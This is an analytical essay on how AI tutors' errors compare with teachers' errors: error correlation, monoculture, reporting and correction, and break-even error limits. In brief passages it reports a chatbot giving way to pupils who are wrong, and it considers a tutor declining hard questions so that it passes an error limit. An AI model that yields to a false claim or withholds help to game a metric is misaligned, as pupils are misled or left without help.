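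This method lowers the error rate but makes the errors that different pupils receive more correlated. Before the vote, two pupils asking for help with the same statistics problem might get different answers, one right and one wrong. Afterwards both get the same answer, so the remaining errors reach every pupil who asks.

The Munich exam gives a rough idea of r for an AI tutor. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, 64 of GPT-4's 167 errors fell on two of the 38 tasks. If the errors had been independent, each task would have had about four. Comparing the actual spread between tasks with the spread expected by chance gives an r of roughly 0.15 for two students on the same task. The standard deviation in the example above would then be about 8.5 points, as if seven independent teachers had taught the 1,000 pupils. The estimate depends heavily on those two tasks and on a 2023 model.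 It probably overstates the correlation in ordinary use, where pupils bring different questions.

Researchers disagree about whether slips make up a larger share of better models' errors. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, sampled answers to the same questions at least 30 times and split the errors into a part that repeats and a part that varies. In one family of models, the larger versions' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the varying part stayed the same or grew. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that answers can also vary because a question is ambiguous or gives no reason to prefer one answer. They add that most standard measures show the opposite trend when applied to the same data. When they asked OpenAI and Anthropic models 175 clear questions 20 times each,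 the models took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

Those 175 questions often came from safety tests and had little to do with school subjects. But the two papers agree on what matters most for tutoring. School topics are easy for a current model, so its remaining errors will probably tend to repeat.

Repetition also makes an error look more trustworthy. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 people on a graduate course asked OpenAI models graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. A school tutor would be wrong much less often, given the level of these questions. Still, a pupil who checks a doubtful reply by asking the same tutor again learns little from getting the same answer.

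### Errors that teachers share

The figure for 40 teachers assumes that they err independently, which is too generous. Teachers go to the same colleges and teach from the same books. Kinghorn's Ms Mepps got her wrong definition of humidity from a colleague, and most American middle-school pupils once used the faulty science books that Hubisz's team audited. The teachers who gave pupils a misleading picture of climate science were also mostly making related errors.

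The formula can account for this by treating the 40 teachers as the units. If the correlation between two teachers' errors is 0.2, the variance is 0.0475 × (1 + 39 × 0.2)/40 and the standard deviation is 10.2 points, compared with 8.5 points for the AI tutor with an r of 0.15. The 0.2 is only an illustration, but a modest amount of shared training or a shared textbook could make a school system's errors as correlated as an AI tutor's.

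Researchers could cheaply measure how correlated teachers' errors are by giving a few hundred teachers the same multiple-choice test, as SACMEQ did, and counting how often two teachers who got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Computer scientists have already done this for language models.

### One algorithm for everyone

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where farmers who all plant the same crop can lose it to a single disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a sudden shock like a crop disease (*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, 2021).

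In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire must take the algorithm's second choice. If it had ranked the candidates itself, it would often have got its first choice. Under the model's conditions, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice, so a second independent ranking has value.

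Kleinberg and Raghavan studied two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates. They proved that even when an algorithm is more accurate than the firms' own judgement, and each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, the two hires together can be worse than if neither firm had used it. Part of each firm's gain is the other's loss, because a firm that picks more accurately leaves weaker candidates for the other.

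This result applies only partly to tutoring. Pupils don't compete for correct explanations, so a more accurate shared tutor lowers the average number of errors. Even in hiring, the danger may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related kind of job market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. But pupils still benefit from independent opinions, and they lose some of that benefit when the friend, the homework helper and the revision app all depend on one model.

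### Asking a different AI

Different language models often make the same mistakes, so using several AI products may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions when both were wrong.

| Set of models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
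|---|---|---|---|
| 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has publicly described a connection. A school that buys two tutoring products for variety may therefore get much the same errors from both.

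Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenge such measurements in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, arguing that models may agree simply because some questions are hard and contain a tempting wrong option. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty, most of the extra agreement disappeared and some of it became slightly negative. But the adjustment has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a mistake, the method treats that question as hard and the shared mistake vanishes from the results. The researchers showed this by first testing only OpenAI's models, which looked unrelated until models from other companies were added. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible adjustment can explain away any pattern of agreement.

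A pupil who wants a second opinion gets the same wrong answer whatever the cause of the shared error. The cause matters more when a school compares AI tutors with teachers. A tempting wrong option may mislead teachers too, and replacing them with AI would then increase the correlation between errors by less than one would estimate from the raw figures.

There is some evidence that models choose the same wrong answers as students. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, gave open models of various sizes 3,202 multiple-choice questions that real students had answered. When a model chose a wrong letter, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice. The share fell to between 39% and 44% when the researchers instead measured how likely each model was to write out each answer in full. Larger models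 made far fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were about as student-like as those of small models.

Pupils may find errors of this kind especially hard to catch. Many learners in Li's chatbot experiment judged a reply by whether it matched what they already believed, so a tutor that repeats a common misconception will seem right to the pupils who hold it.

Shared errors also limit how well one AI can check another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He used a version of the formula above, in which k judges with average correlation r are equivalent to k/[1 + (k − 1)r] independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimated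 that panels of people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. This estimate may be too high because he took the majority view of the same pool of people as the correct answer.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%.

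Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. No method of choosing among their answers could have been right on those problems. Current models solve much harder maths, so for some of the 17, the answer key may have been wrong or the automatic marking may have rejected a correct answer. A faulty key can mislead every tutor that relies on it.

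A second model that checks a tutor's replies catches fewer errors if it makes the same mistakes. Suppose the tutor is wrong in 1% of its replies. If the checker misses 10% of errors at random, pupils see errors in 0.1% of replies. If it also shares half of the tutor's mistakes, and so approves them, pupils see errors in 0.55%. Khanmigo checks maths with a separate component that runs code. That component should share fewer of the language model's errors, though code built on a misread question will still give a wrong answer. Shared errors also affect audits in which a model judges the tutor. Kim and colleagues found that each model they used as a judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

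### Who notices an error

Once an error has reached pupils, the harm depends on who notices it and who hears about the correction.

| | Teacher | Textbook | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can notice | The teacher, her pupils or a colleague | Any reader of any copy | The pupil in that conversation, or someone who reads the transcripts |
| Time to a correction | Seconds if a pupil speaks up, but possibly never | Usually months, and sometimes until the next edition | Seconds within a conversation, but unknown for the cause |
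| Learners the correction helps | Her own classes | Readers of the corrected version | Every later user, if the developer fixes the cause |
| Do misled learners find out? | Often, because she sees them again | Rarely | Only if the developer traces and contacts them |

Daisy Christodoulou, who writes for the assessment company No More Marking, points out in *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* that a teacher often learns of a mistake because two or three puzzled pupils put up their hands. A pupil alone with a chatbot has no such process, and she argues that schools need new systems for catching AI errors. She also expects textbooks to be close to error-free by a second edition, but the Texas fines and Hubisz's audit make that doubtful.

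A simple calculation supports her point about classes. In Li's experiment, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. If each of 25 pupils independently had the same chance, at least one would report the error 98% of the time. The real figure must be lower, because classmates have many of the same gaps in their knowledge and may be shy. Teachers can't catch all the remaining errors alone, since those in Kinghorn's thesis noticed fewer than half of the gaps that their own errors revealed.

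The users of an AI tutor could together help correct its errors, as a class does for a teacher, but only if the errors are systematic. If 1,000 pupils get the same false explanation and 15% report it, the developer receives 150 reports of one problem. If each pupil meets a different slip, the 150 reports are unrelated, and correcting one slip doesn't fix the others. Christodoulou estimates that a pupil who uses a tutor like Eedi's in every maths lesson would meet about 12 errors a year. If these were systematic and the same for the whole year group, 12 corrections would remove them all. If they were slips, the developer could only try to lower the overall error rate.

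Pupils sometimes correct a chatbot in conversation. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that undergraduates often caught wrong or contradictory answers in their chats and asked again. ChatGPT then typically apologised and recalculated. That may help the student who objected, but the next student is left with the same error. Correction by pupils is also unreliable, because a chatbot may give way to a pupil who is wrong, as happened in about 14% of Kasneci and Kasneci's scripted dialogues.

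Other students notice an error and let it pass. One participant in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* saw from the model answers that the AI tutor had accepted a wrong explanation of some code, and called the mistake "expected". Participants usually explained away a tutor's mistakes, whether they thought the tutor was human or AI, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected them. This does little harm with a human tutor, who may remember the mistake, but with an AI tutor it means that the developer never hears of it.

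Errors that repeat take much less time to remove before pupils see them than errors that differ for each pupil. In Pardos and Bhandari's experiment, someone checked the 75 prepared hints in 47 minutes, or about 38 seconds each. Each hint needed checking only once, however many pupils later read it. If an AI tutor wrote a new reply to each of the 75 problems for each of 1,000 pupils, checking them at the same speed would take 783 hours. The supervising teachers in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* had this kind of work, because each edit corrected only one message.

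### A week against ten years

Suppose again that 1,000 pupils a year study a topic, 25 of them in each of 40 school weeks. If 40 teachers share the pupils equally and two of the teachers (5%) always get the topic wrong, those two mislead 50 pupils a year, or 500 over ten years if nobody corrects them. If one AI tutor teaches all the pupils and always gets the topic wrong, but the developer fixes the error after a week, it misleads 25 pupils.

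| What happens | Pupils misled |
|---|---|
| Two teachers are wrong for ten years | 500 |
| Two teachers are wrong for one year | 50 |
| The AI is wrong for one week, and pupils study the topic throughout the year | 25 |
| The AI is wrong for 20 weeks, and pupils study the topic throughout the year | 500 |
| The AI is wrong for one week, and all pupils study the topic in that week | 1,000 |

In this example, a shared error that lasts two weeks misleads as many pupils as the two teachers' errors do in a year. The shared error does more harm than the teachers' errors if the developer takes longer than two weeks to correct it, if a national scheme of work puts every class on the same topic at once, or if a pupil in each teacher's class points out the teacher's mistake on the first day.

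The number of pupils using the tutor doesn't affect this balance, because with 100,000 pupils both arrangements mislead 100 times as many. But a larger group reports an error sooner, so the developer of a popular tutor has a better chance of fixing it within a week.

The reporting rate therefore largely determines the harm. If a developer investigates after ten reports and 15% of misled pupils send one, about 67 pupils will have learned the topic wrongly by then. If 1% send one, 1,000 pupils will have, which is a full year of pupils in this example. Shared errors lose their main advantage if pupils can't easily report them or the developer doesn't read the reports.

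The table covers only a topic that the AI tutor gets wrong. If the tutor has the same 5% chance of error as each teacher, it will teach an average of 19 topics out of 20 correctly to everyone. If no errors are ever corrected, AI tutoring and human teaching both mislead an average of 50 pupils per topic each year. The AI tutor's advantage therefore depends on how quickly errors are corrected.

Fixing the cause of an error doesn't help pupils who have already learned the false version. A teacher can start the next lesson with a correction. A developer could send a message to every pupil who received the wrong explanation, which a textbook publisher can rarely do. If 1,000 pupils had learned a topic wrongly and the message corrected 80% of them, 200 would still have it wrong. To know which pupils to message, the developer has to keep conversations linked to their accounts, which some schools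 and parents may not want.

### Whether a correction lasts

Published research on AI tutors seems to contain no documented case in which a pupil reported an error, the developer fixed it, and someone later checked that it had not come back. Texas publishes a list of known textbook errors, and some open textbooks log their changes. A similar public log for an AI tutor would let schools see how long its corrections take.

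Correcting a language model is also less predictable than correcting a book. A publisher who changes 1/8 to 5/8 in an answer key alters nothing else. A developer may rewrite the tutor's instructions, give it the correct solution or switch to a newer model, but new instructions or a new model can also affect replies on other topics. The Playlab chatbots with extra instructions had fewer conversations with incorrect content, but they more often gave full solutions too early.

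An update can also bring back an old error, and nobody can check for this without knowing which version of the model gave each reply. The runs Ding analysed did not record the exact version, so he had to repeat part of the experiment with a named version to confirm the main result.

A careful developer would turn every reported error into a test question and ask each question many times after every update, because an error may return only occasionally. If a tutor makes the old mistake in 5% of its replies, asking the question 20 times has about a 64% chance of revealing it, and asking 60 times raises that to about 95%.

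## Choosing a limit: the arguments, the rules and a worked example

A school can decide how many errors to accept from an AI tutor in four ways. It can hold every tutor to one fixed limit, ask for the accuracy of an average teacher, ask for fewer errors than a particular pupil would otherwise meet, or set the error count aside and choose whatever leaves pupils knowing most. The resulting limits differ by a factor of more than ten.

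### One limit for every tutor

Pupils can't reliably check a tutor. The adults in Li's statistics experiment reported only about 15% of the errors they encountered. The developer can check much more thoroughly by reading thousands of conversations, counting the errors in each topic and testing new versions before pupils use them. When a seller can measure a danger that customers can't see, as with unsafe milk, the law usually makes the seller responsible for it.

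Without a limit, competition may not make AI tutors accurate enough. In *Research companion notes*, which accompany an essay on AI tutors for medical and nursing students, Rowe and Schuwirth (2026) apply the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay extra for a good one, so sellers have little reason to offer it. Students can't tell an accurate tutor from an inaccurate one either, so a company that spends heavily on accuracy may gain no users.

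This argument supports compulsory publication at least as well as it supports a limit, because schools do much of the buying and could compare tutors if companies published error rates measured in the same way.

A fixed limit can also make a tutor less useful, because the easiest way to meet it is to stop answering hard questions. Suppose pupils ask a tutor 900 easy questions, of which it gets 0.5% wrong, and 100 hard ones, of which it gets 8% wrong. Its overall error rate is 1.25%, so it fails a limit of 1%. If the developer has it decline the hard questions, the rate falls to 0.5% and it passes, but pupils no longer get 92 correct answers on the questions they most needed help with.

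A very strict error limit could keep AI tutors out of schools for a long time. Christodoulou of No More Marking warns that getting from 99% accuracy to 99.9% is often as hard as getting from nothing to 90%. Pupils with nobody else to ask would lose the most from the delay.

Someone who proposes a limit of one error in 200 messages has to explain why it isn't one in 50 or one in 2,000, usually by comparing it with a standard such as the error rate of a good textbook.

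### The accuracy of an average teacher

Schools employ teachers who make mistakes, so it seems inconsistent to reject software that makes no more mistakes than they do. Parents would understand this limit, and it would become stricter if teachers became more accurate.

But schools put up with a teacher's errors because of everything else she does. She keeps thirty pupils working, notices when one has stopped trying, and can correct a mistake the next day. An AI tutor with the same error rate and none of these abilities is less useful.

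An average also doesn't show which pupils would be better or worse off. Suppose three teachers make 20, 50 and 80 major errors a year. A tutor that makes 50 matches their average, but if it replaced all three, the first teacher's pupils would meet more than twice as many errors as before, while the third teacher's pupils would meet fewer.

### What a pupil would otherwise have

Comparing the AI tutor with each pupil's real alternative avoids this problem. Rowe and Schuwirth point out that a medical student who gives up on the textbook asks a tired junior doctor or a classmate, or searches the web. Any of these may be wrong more often than a decent AI tutor, and none leaves a record that anyone could audit.

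This seems the fairest comparison for the pupil, but it is harder for a school to make because it often has to guess what pupils do at home. The alternative can also get worse once the school introduces the tutor, because pupils may stop reading the textbook, much as the University of Maryland's assistant seems to have displaced other study, or the school may cut its human tutoring to save money. The school should compare the tutor with what pupils would have had if it had never bought one, including whatever else the money could have paid for. Khanmigo costs $15 per pupil per year, which would buy 12 minutes with the human tutors in *StudentBench*, at $75 an hour.

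### Lower baselines for poorer pupils

If an AI tutor only has to be more accurate than the alternative, a tutor that is wrong in 2% of its messages could be acceptable in a school with weak teachers and unacceptable in a school with strong ones. The pupils who already have the worst teaching would get the least accurate tutors, and officials could defend this as applying the same rule to everyone.

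The UK government hopes to offer AI tutoring to as many as 450,000 children on free school meals in England by the end of 2027. Few of them have a private tutor, so almost any competent tool would pass if compared with what they would otherwise have. The government has instead chosen to compare the tools with one-to-one tutoring, which is a much higher standard.

The reply to the objection is that rejecting the 2% tutor doesn't give anyone a better teacher. If pupils learn more with the tutor than without it, a school that rejects it as unfair leaves them worse off and makes no difference to richer pupils nearby.

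That reply is sound, but it shows only that the tutor is better than nothing, not that the school should buy it. Good teachers are scarce, and a school that hires one takes her from somewhere else. Software can serve one more pupil for very little money, and the cheapest model to pass the individual equivalence test in *StudentBench* cost about 7 cents for an hour's session. If a tutor with an error rate of 0.5% is on sale at a similar price, no school has a reason to accept 2%, however weak its teachers are. The baseline can settle whether a tutor is worth having at all, but a school choosing between tutors should judge them against the best one it can afford.

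The difficulty comes back if the accurate tutor costs a lot more or needs a faster connection than the school has. Companies have a motive to put free users on a smaller model, which may be wrong far more often. A single limit for all pupils would then protect the poorer ones only if somebody paid for the more accurate tutor. Otherwise they would be left without an AI tutor.

### A popular tutor that is often wrong

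Michael Rowe, of the University of Lincoln, made the boldest case for tolerating errors in an earlier version of the essay. He argued that AI tutors that are wrong 10% to 15% of the time can do more good than accurate materials that students leave unopened. His headline comparison is between a tutor that is 90% accurate and used by 70% of students, and a system that is 99% accurate and used by 10%. His formula is:

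Net learning benefit = U × [(1 − E) × B + E × C − A]

U is the share of students who use the tutor, and E is its error rate. B is what a student learns from correct guidance, C is the effect of wrong guidance (negative if it does harm), and A is what the student would have learned without the tutor.

The term U stands outside the brackets, so wider use multiplies the tutor's net effect, whether that is good or harmful. Wider use can therefore never turn a bad tutor into a good one, and the argument depends on how much damage an error does.

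To test this, suppose that students would otherwise learn nothing, so A is zero, and that one error cancels the benefit of L correct replies. The benefits below are averages over all students, in units of the benefit of one correct reply.

| Correct replies undone by one error (L) | 90% accurate, used by 70% | 99% accurate, used by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 7.7 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
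| 10 | −0.07 | 0.09 |

The popular tutor is much more useful than its rival if errors do little harm. Its advantage disappears when one error undoes about eight correct replies, and if one error undoes more than nine, students are worse off than they would be with no tutor.

Rowe assumes that errors do little harm. In his maths example, pupils have mastered 65% of the material, 70% of them use the tutor, and it is right 87% of the time. Correct guidance adds 15 percentage points, and 20% of errors persist. The gain is 0.87 × 0.70 × 15, or 9.1 points, and the loss is 0.13 × 0.70 × 20, or 1.8 points. He multiplies the difference by 1.15 for the extra practice pupils do, which brings mastery to 73.4%.

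On these figures, a tutor that was wrong 43% of the time would still break even, because 0.57 × 15 is about the same as 0.43 × 20. Few teachers would believe that. If 85% of errors persisted, roughly the share that Li's learners failed to report, the break-even error rate would be 15%, and the tutor in the example would add 1.4 points before the multiplier instead of 7.3.

Li measured reports during a single session, whereas Rowe's 20% describes what remains after homework, class discussion and tests, so the true figure is probably between the two. But Rowe gives no references for the 20%, and his results for less favourable assumptions don't follow from his own method. With a multiplier of 1.05, for example, his method gives a gain of 7.7 points, but he lists 6.7.

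The later essay is much more cautious. Rowe and Schuwirth now separate errors by their consequences, since a tutor that gives a nursing student the wrong drug dose could harm a patient. They want accuracy above 95% for doses and other safety-critical content, and accept 85% to 90% for explaining concepts. Even the stricter figure looks lax, because it would allow nearly one wrong dose in 20.

They also doubt that students correct AI errors as readily as errors from other sources. A student can ask a lecturer to justify a claim or trace a textbook's claim to its source, but a chatbot may agree with whatever the student says. Their correction rates come from teachers and books, and they consider the assumption that these rates also hold for AI the biggest gap in their evidence. But in one experiment they cite, researchers deliberately gave an AI tutor some misconceptions, and by the end of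 term its students did no worse on those concepts than students who hadn't used it.

A semester-long trial found no difference in achievement, which suggests that heavy use may not produce learning. Struggling students also tend to use optional help less than strong students do, so a voluntary tutor could widen the gap between them.

The notes, dated April 2026, also list the weakest assumptions in the model. Rowe and Schuwirth think it "almost certainly wrong" to treat accuracy and use as independent, because students who notice errors may stop using the tutor. Suppose a pupil notices 15% of the errors she meets and gives up after noticing three. She will leave after about 20 errors. If the tutor sends 50 messages a lesson and 10% of them are wrong, she will leave after four lessons. At an error rate of 0.14%, she will stay for more than a year and a half. The inaccurate tutor therefore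 soon loses its pupils, except those who can't see that it is wrong.

### What the rules ask for

England has no numerical limit, but the Department for Education's product safety standards, *Generative AI*, include expectations that bear on errors. Developers should test new versions and models before release and keep records of what pupils type and the product's replies. Products shouldn't flatter users or express unjustified confidence, and suppliers need robust, transparent evidence for their claims. A developer could follow all of this and still sell a tutor that is wrong in 5% of its messages. The department also expects a formal complaints procedure for safety issues, but a false statement about the Moon's gravity may not count as one.

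In February 2026 the department was asked in a parliamentary question whether it had assessed how incorrect information from AI tutors affects children's attainment. Bailey, a minister, pointed to trials that are generating evidence but gave no figure (Bailey 2026, *Education*).

A numerical limit on errors may come later. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, a procurement notice from April 2026, invites companies to bid for up to eight contracts to research and design a "high-quality, all-encompassing standard" for AI tutors. The companies must work with schools that mostly have above-average numbers of poor pupils, and the department will share the result with the wider market. The notice doesn't specify how accurate a tutor should be, so the companies that will have to meet the standard may also help decide its accuracy requirement.

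The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a legal requirement. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Developers must state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. The standard therefore changes as technology improves, and it includes no number or comparison with teachers.

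Even this rule would not apply to most AI tutors. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish feedback that helps a pupil improve from assessment that counts towards a grade. A tutor that only gives feedback and guidance is not high-risk, and an app that students choose to use on their own usually isn't either. But an assistant that writes a graded report at the end of each unit is high-risk if the teacher uses the report to decide final grades. Under this reading, a tutor could teach a whole class that a gate adds 10 feet to the fencing without breaking the accuracy rule, because its developer would have to declare its accuracy only if its marks counted towards a grade.

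The argument that a wrong grade can close off a course or a career leaves out the pupil who gets a poor grade because of what the tutor taught.

Even for graded work, the duty hasn't taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk uses in education to 2 December 2027. Products already on sale by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The technical standards that could spell out the duties are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

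### Errors in a school year

Without an official limit, a school can work out its own. Researchers count the errors of AI tutors and teachers in very different ways, so it helps to compare the two by errors per year. Christodoulou assumes that a pupil exchanges 50 messages with the tutor in every maths lesson, with five lessons a week for 35 weeks. That makes 175 lessons and 8,750 messages. At 0.14%, the rate of known errors in the Eedi drafts, the pupil would see about 12 errors a year.

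This figure is based on only five errors. Another sample of the same size could easily have contained two or ten, and the usual 95% range for the yearly total is about 4 to 28.

The best figures for teachers are the rates of major errors in the American lessons that Hill and colleagues filmed, counted per lesson or per segment (7.6 segments to a lesson).

| Source of errors | Calculation | Errors a year |
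|---|---|---|
| AI tutor, known errors in all Eedi drafts | 8,750 × 0.14% | 12 |
| AI tutor, error rate among the Eedi drafts that teachers edited | 8,750 × 0.54% | 47 |
| American teachers, lessons with a major error | 175 × 29% | 51 |
| American teachers, segments with a major error | 175 × 7.6 × 6% | 80 |
| AI tutor, Munich statistics feedback | 8,750 × 7% | 610 |

The Munich rate is too old, and its definition of error too broad, to describe a good tutor today, but it shows how quickly errors add up at rates that sound tolerable. At the 10% to 15% that Rowe would accept, the total would be between 875 and about 1,300 errors.

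The table compares unlike things. A message is a sentence or two to one pupil, while a segment is several minutes of talk to a whole class. Raters mark a segment once however many major errors it contains, so the teachers' totals are too low if some segments contain several. Major errors are serious by definition, whereas some of the faulty Eedi drafts had only trivial errors. A year of lessons and a year of messages are comparable only in that they could fill the same maths periods. Christodoulou notes that the trial didn't report how often its human tutors were wrong, and she thinks the average teacher might well make one error for every thousand "messages" spoken.

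### The break-even error rate

The harm that errors do to a pupil over a year is the number of errors, times the share that nobody catches, times the harm each uncaught error does. The AI tutor breaks even when its total equals the teacher's.

Let T be the number of a teacher's errors that go uncorrected in a year. Let M be the number of messages from the AI tutor, p its error rate per message and u the share of its errors that the pupil doesn't catch. Let r be the harm of an AI error divided by the harm of a teacher's. The two totals are equal when M × p × r × u = T, and so:

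p = T ÷ (M × r × u)

T is between 51 and 80, depending on whether one counts lessons or segments, and M is 8,750. If the pupil catches 15% of the errors, as Li's learners did, u is 0.85. If each error does equal harm, r is 1. M × u is about 7,438, so the break-even rate is between 51 ÷ 7,438 and 80 ÷ 7,438, or roughly 0.7% to 1.1% of messages.

By this estimate, the known errors in the Eedi drafts leave plenty of room, and the 0.54% rate leaves a little. The Playlab chatbots, with very roughly 1.7% of their messages faulty, would do more harm than the teachers. Every one of these verdicts depends on the following assumptions:

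- One faulty message is equivalent to one lesson, or one segment, that contains a major error. This is the weakest assumption, because the units differ in length, audience and seriousness.
- The AI tutor replaces a full year of maths lessons. If pupils use it only for homework, its errors come on top of the teacher's, and the fair comparison is with doing the homework alone.
- The tutor's correct messages teach as well as the teacher's correct explanations. If they teach less well, even a tutor with no errors could be the worse choice.
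- American teachers of nine- to eleven-year-olds, filmed with their consent in 2010–12, stand in for the pupil's own teacher.
- The 15% that adults reported applies to children, and an error that the pupil catches does no harm.
- Nobody corrects the remaining AI errors later, while the teacher's count already leaves out those she put right within the same segment.

Changing one or two of them moves the result a good deal:

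| What changes | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7–1.1% |
| The pupil catches no errors | 0.6–0.9% |
| The pupil catches half the errors | 1.2–1.8% |
| The tutor sends 100 messages a lesson | 0.3–0.5% |
| A teacher's major error does twice as much harm as an AI error | 1.4–2.2% |
| A beginner catches 5% of AI errors, and each does twice as much harm as a teacher's | 0.3–0.5% |
| Teachers make major errors twice as often | 1.4–2.2% |

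The share of errors that pupils catch has a fairly small effect on the limit. If pupils caught none instead of 15%, the limit would be only about a seventh lower, because they miss most errors either way.

An error probably hurts a beginner more than it hurts a confident pupil, but that applies to a teacher's errors too. If both kinds become more harmful by the same factor, r and the break-even rate stay the same. The limit falls only if a beginner is more vulnerable alone with the tutor than in a class, which seems likely because there are no classmates to spot a mistake. If being alone doubles the relative harm, the limit drops to 0.3–0.5%. A school that buys a tutor for pupils who have fallen behind should use a limit in that range.

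The limit is higher in countries where many teachers haven't mastered the curriculum. The doubling in the last row puts it at about 2%, but that doubling is a guess, because the African surveys tested teachers on paper and did not count errors in their lessons.

### When nobody teaches the lesson

The same surveys found 44% of teachers missing from class, and the formula perversely sets a stricter limit for the tutor when teachers are absent. A teacher who misses 44% of her lessons makes 44% fewer errors, so T falls and the limit tightens from 1.4–2.2% to 0.8–1.2%. If she never turns up, T is zero and a single error would rule the tutor out, although this is where a tutor could help most.

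The formula fails because it compares only errors and assumes that the tutor and the alternative provide the same correct teaching. When the alternative is nothing, the school has to weigh the tutor's errors against the good its correct messages do. If an error undoes the good of L correct messages on average, allowing for errors the pupil catches, the tutor breaks even at an error rate of p = 1 ÷ (1 + L). The limit is about 9% if L is 10, 2% if it is 50 and 1% if it is 100.

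Nobody has measured L, but two experiments allow a rough guess. Students in *StudentBench* who spent an hour with an AI tutor gained about 6.5 points more than a control group without one. If the tutor sent 50 messages in that hour, each added about 0.13 points. In Li's experiment, errors lowered learners' success on practice problems by about 35 percentage points. If an error lowers a student's chance of answering one question on a 27-question test by the same amount, it takes about 1.3 points off the expected score, which is as much as ten correct messages add. If the misunderstood idea comes up in five of the questions, the loss is as large as the gain from 50 correct messages.

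That puts the limit for a pupil with no teacher between 2% and 9%. But both experiments involved adults working for a short time, and a misconception that lasted for years and damaged later topics could raise L far above 50. Even so, the girl who gives up on the fencing problem and still thinks the gate makes no difference would probably gain from a tutor that a school with good teachers should reject.

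A school whose teacher is often away can use both limits. The tutor has to meet the stricter one for lessons the teacher would have taught, and the looser one for lessons that would otherwise not happen.

### How much better than break-even

A tutor exactly at the break-even rate leaves pupils no better off than before, and people tend to want more than that from a machine. Researchers have studied how much more most closely for self-driving cars. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people and estimated that people would tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

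Some of this demand comes from people overrating the human alternative. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that people tend to think they drive better than average, so a car that beats the average driver can still seem worse to them than their own driving. Parents may likewise think their child's teacher is better than average, and so expect more of an AI tutor than that it beat the average teacher.

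Waiting until AI tutors are much more accurate than human teachers also does harm. Kalra and Groves (2017), of RAND, estimated that allowing self-driving cars onto the roads once they were 10% safer than the average driver would usually save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. In tutoring, the equivalent harm is a struggling pupil going a year without help. But a crash is obvious and investigators look into it, while a false rule about fractions can go unnoticed until the exam, which is a reason to require some margin from an AI tutor even though its mistakes don't kill anyone.

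A school that wanted the margin from the car survey would divide the break-even rate by four or five. That gives a limit of about 0.14% to 0.27% of messages, or 12 to 24 errors in Christodoulou's school year. The Eedi drafts, with 12 known errors and a plausible range of 4 to 28, would probably pass, provided the supervising teachers didn't miss many errors.
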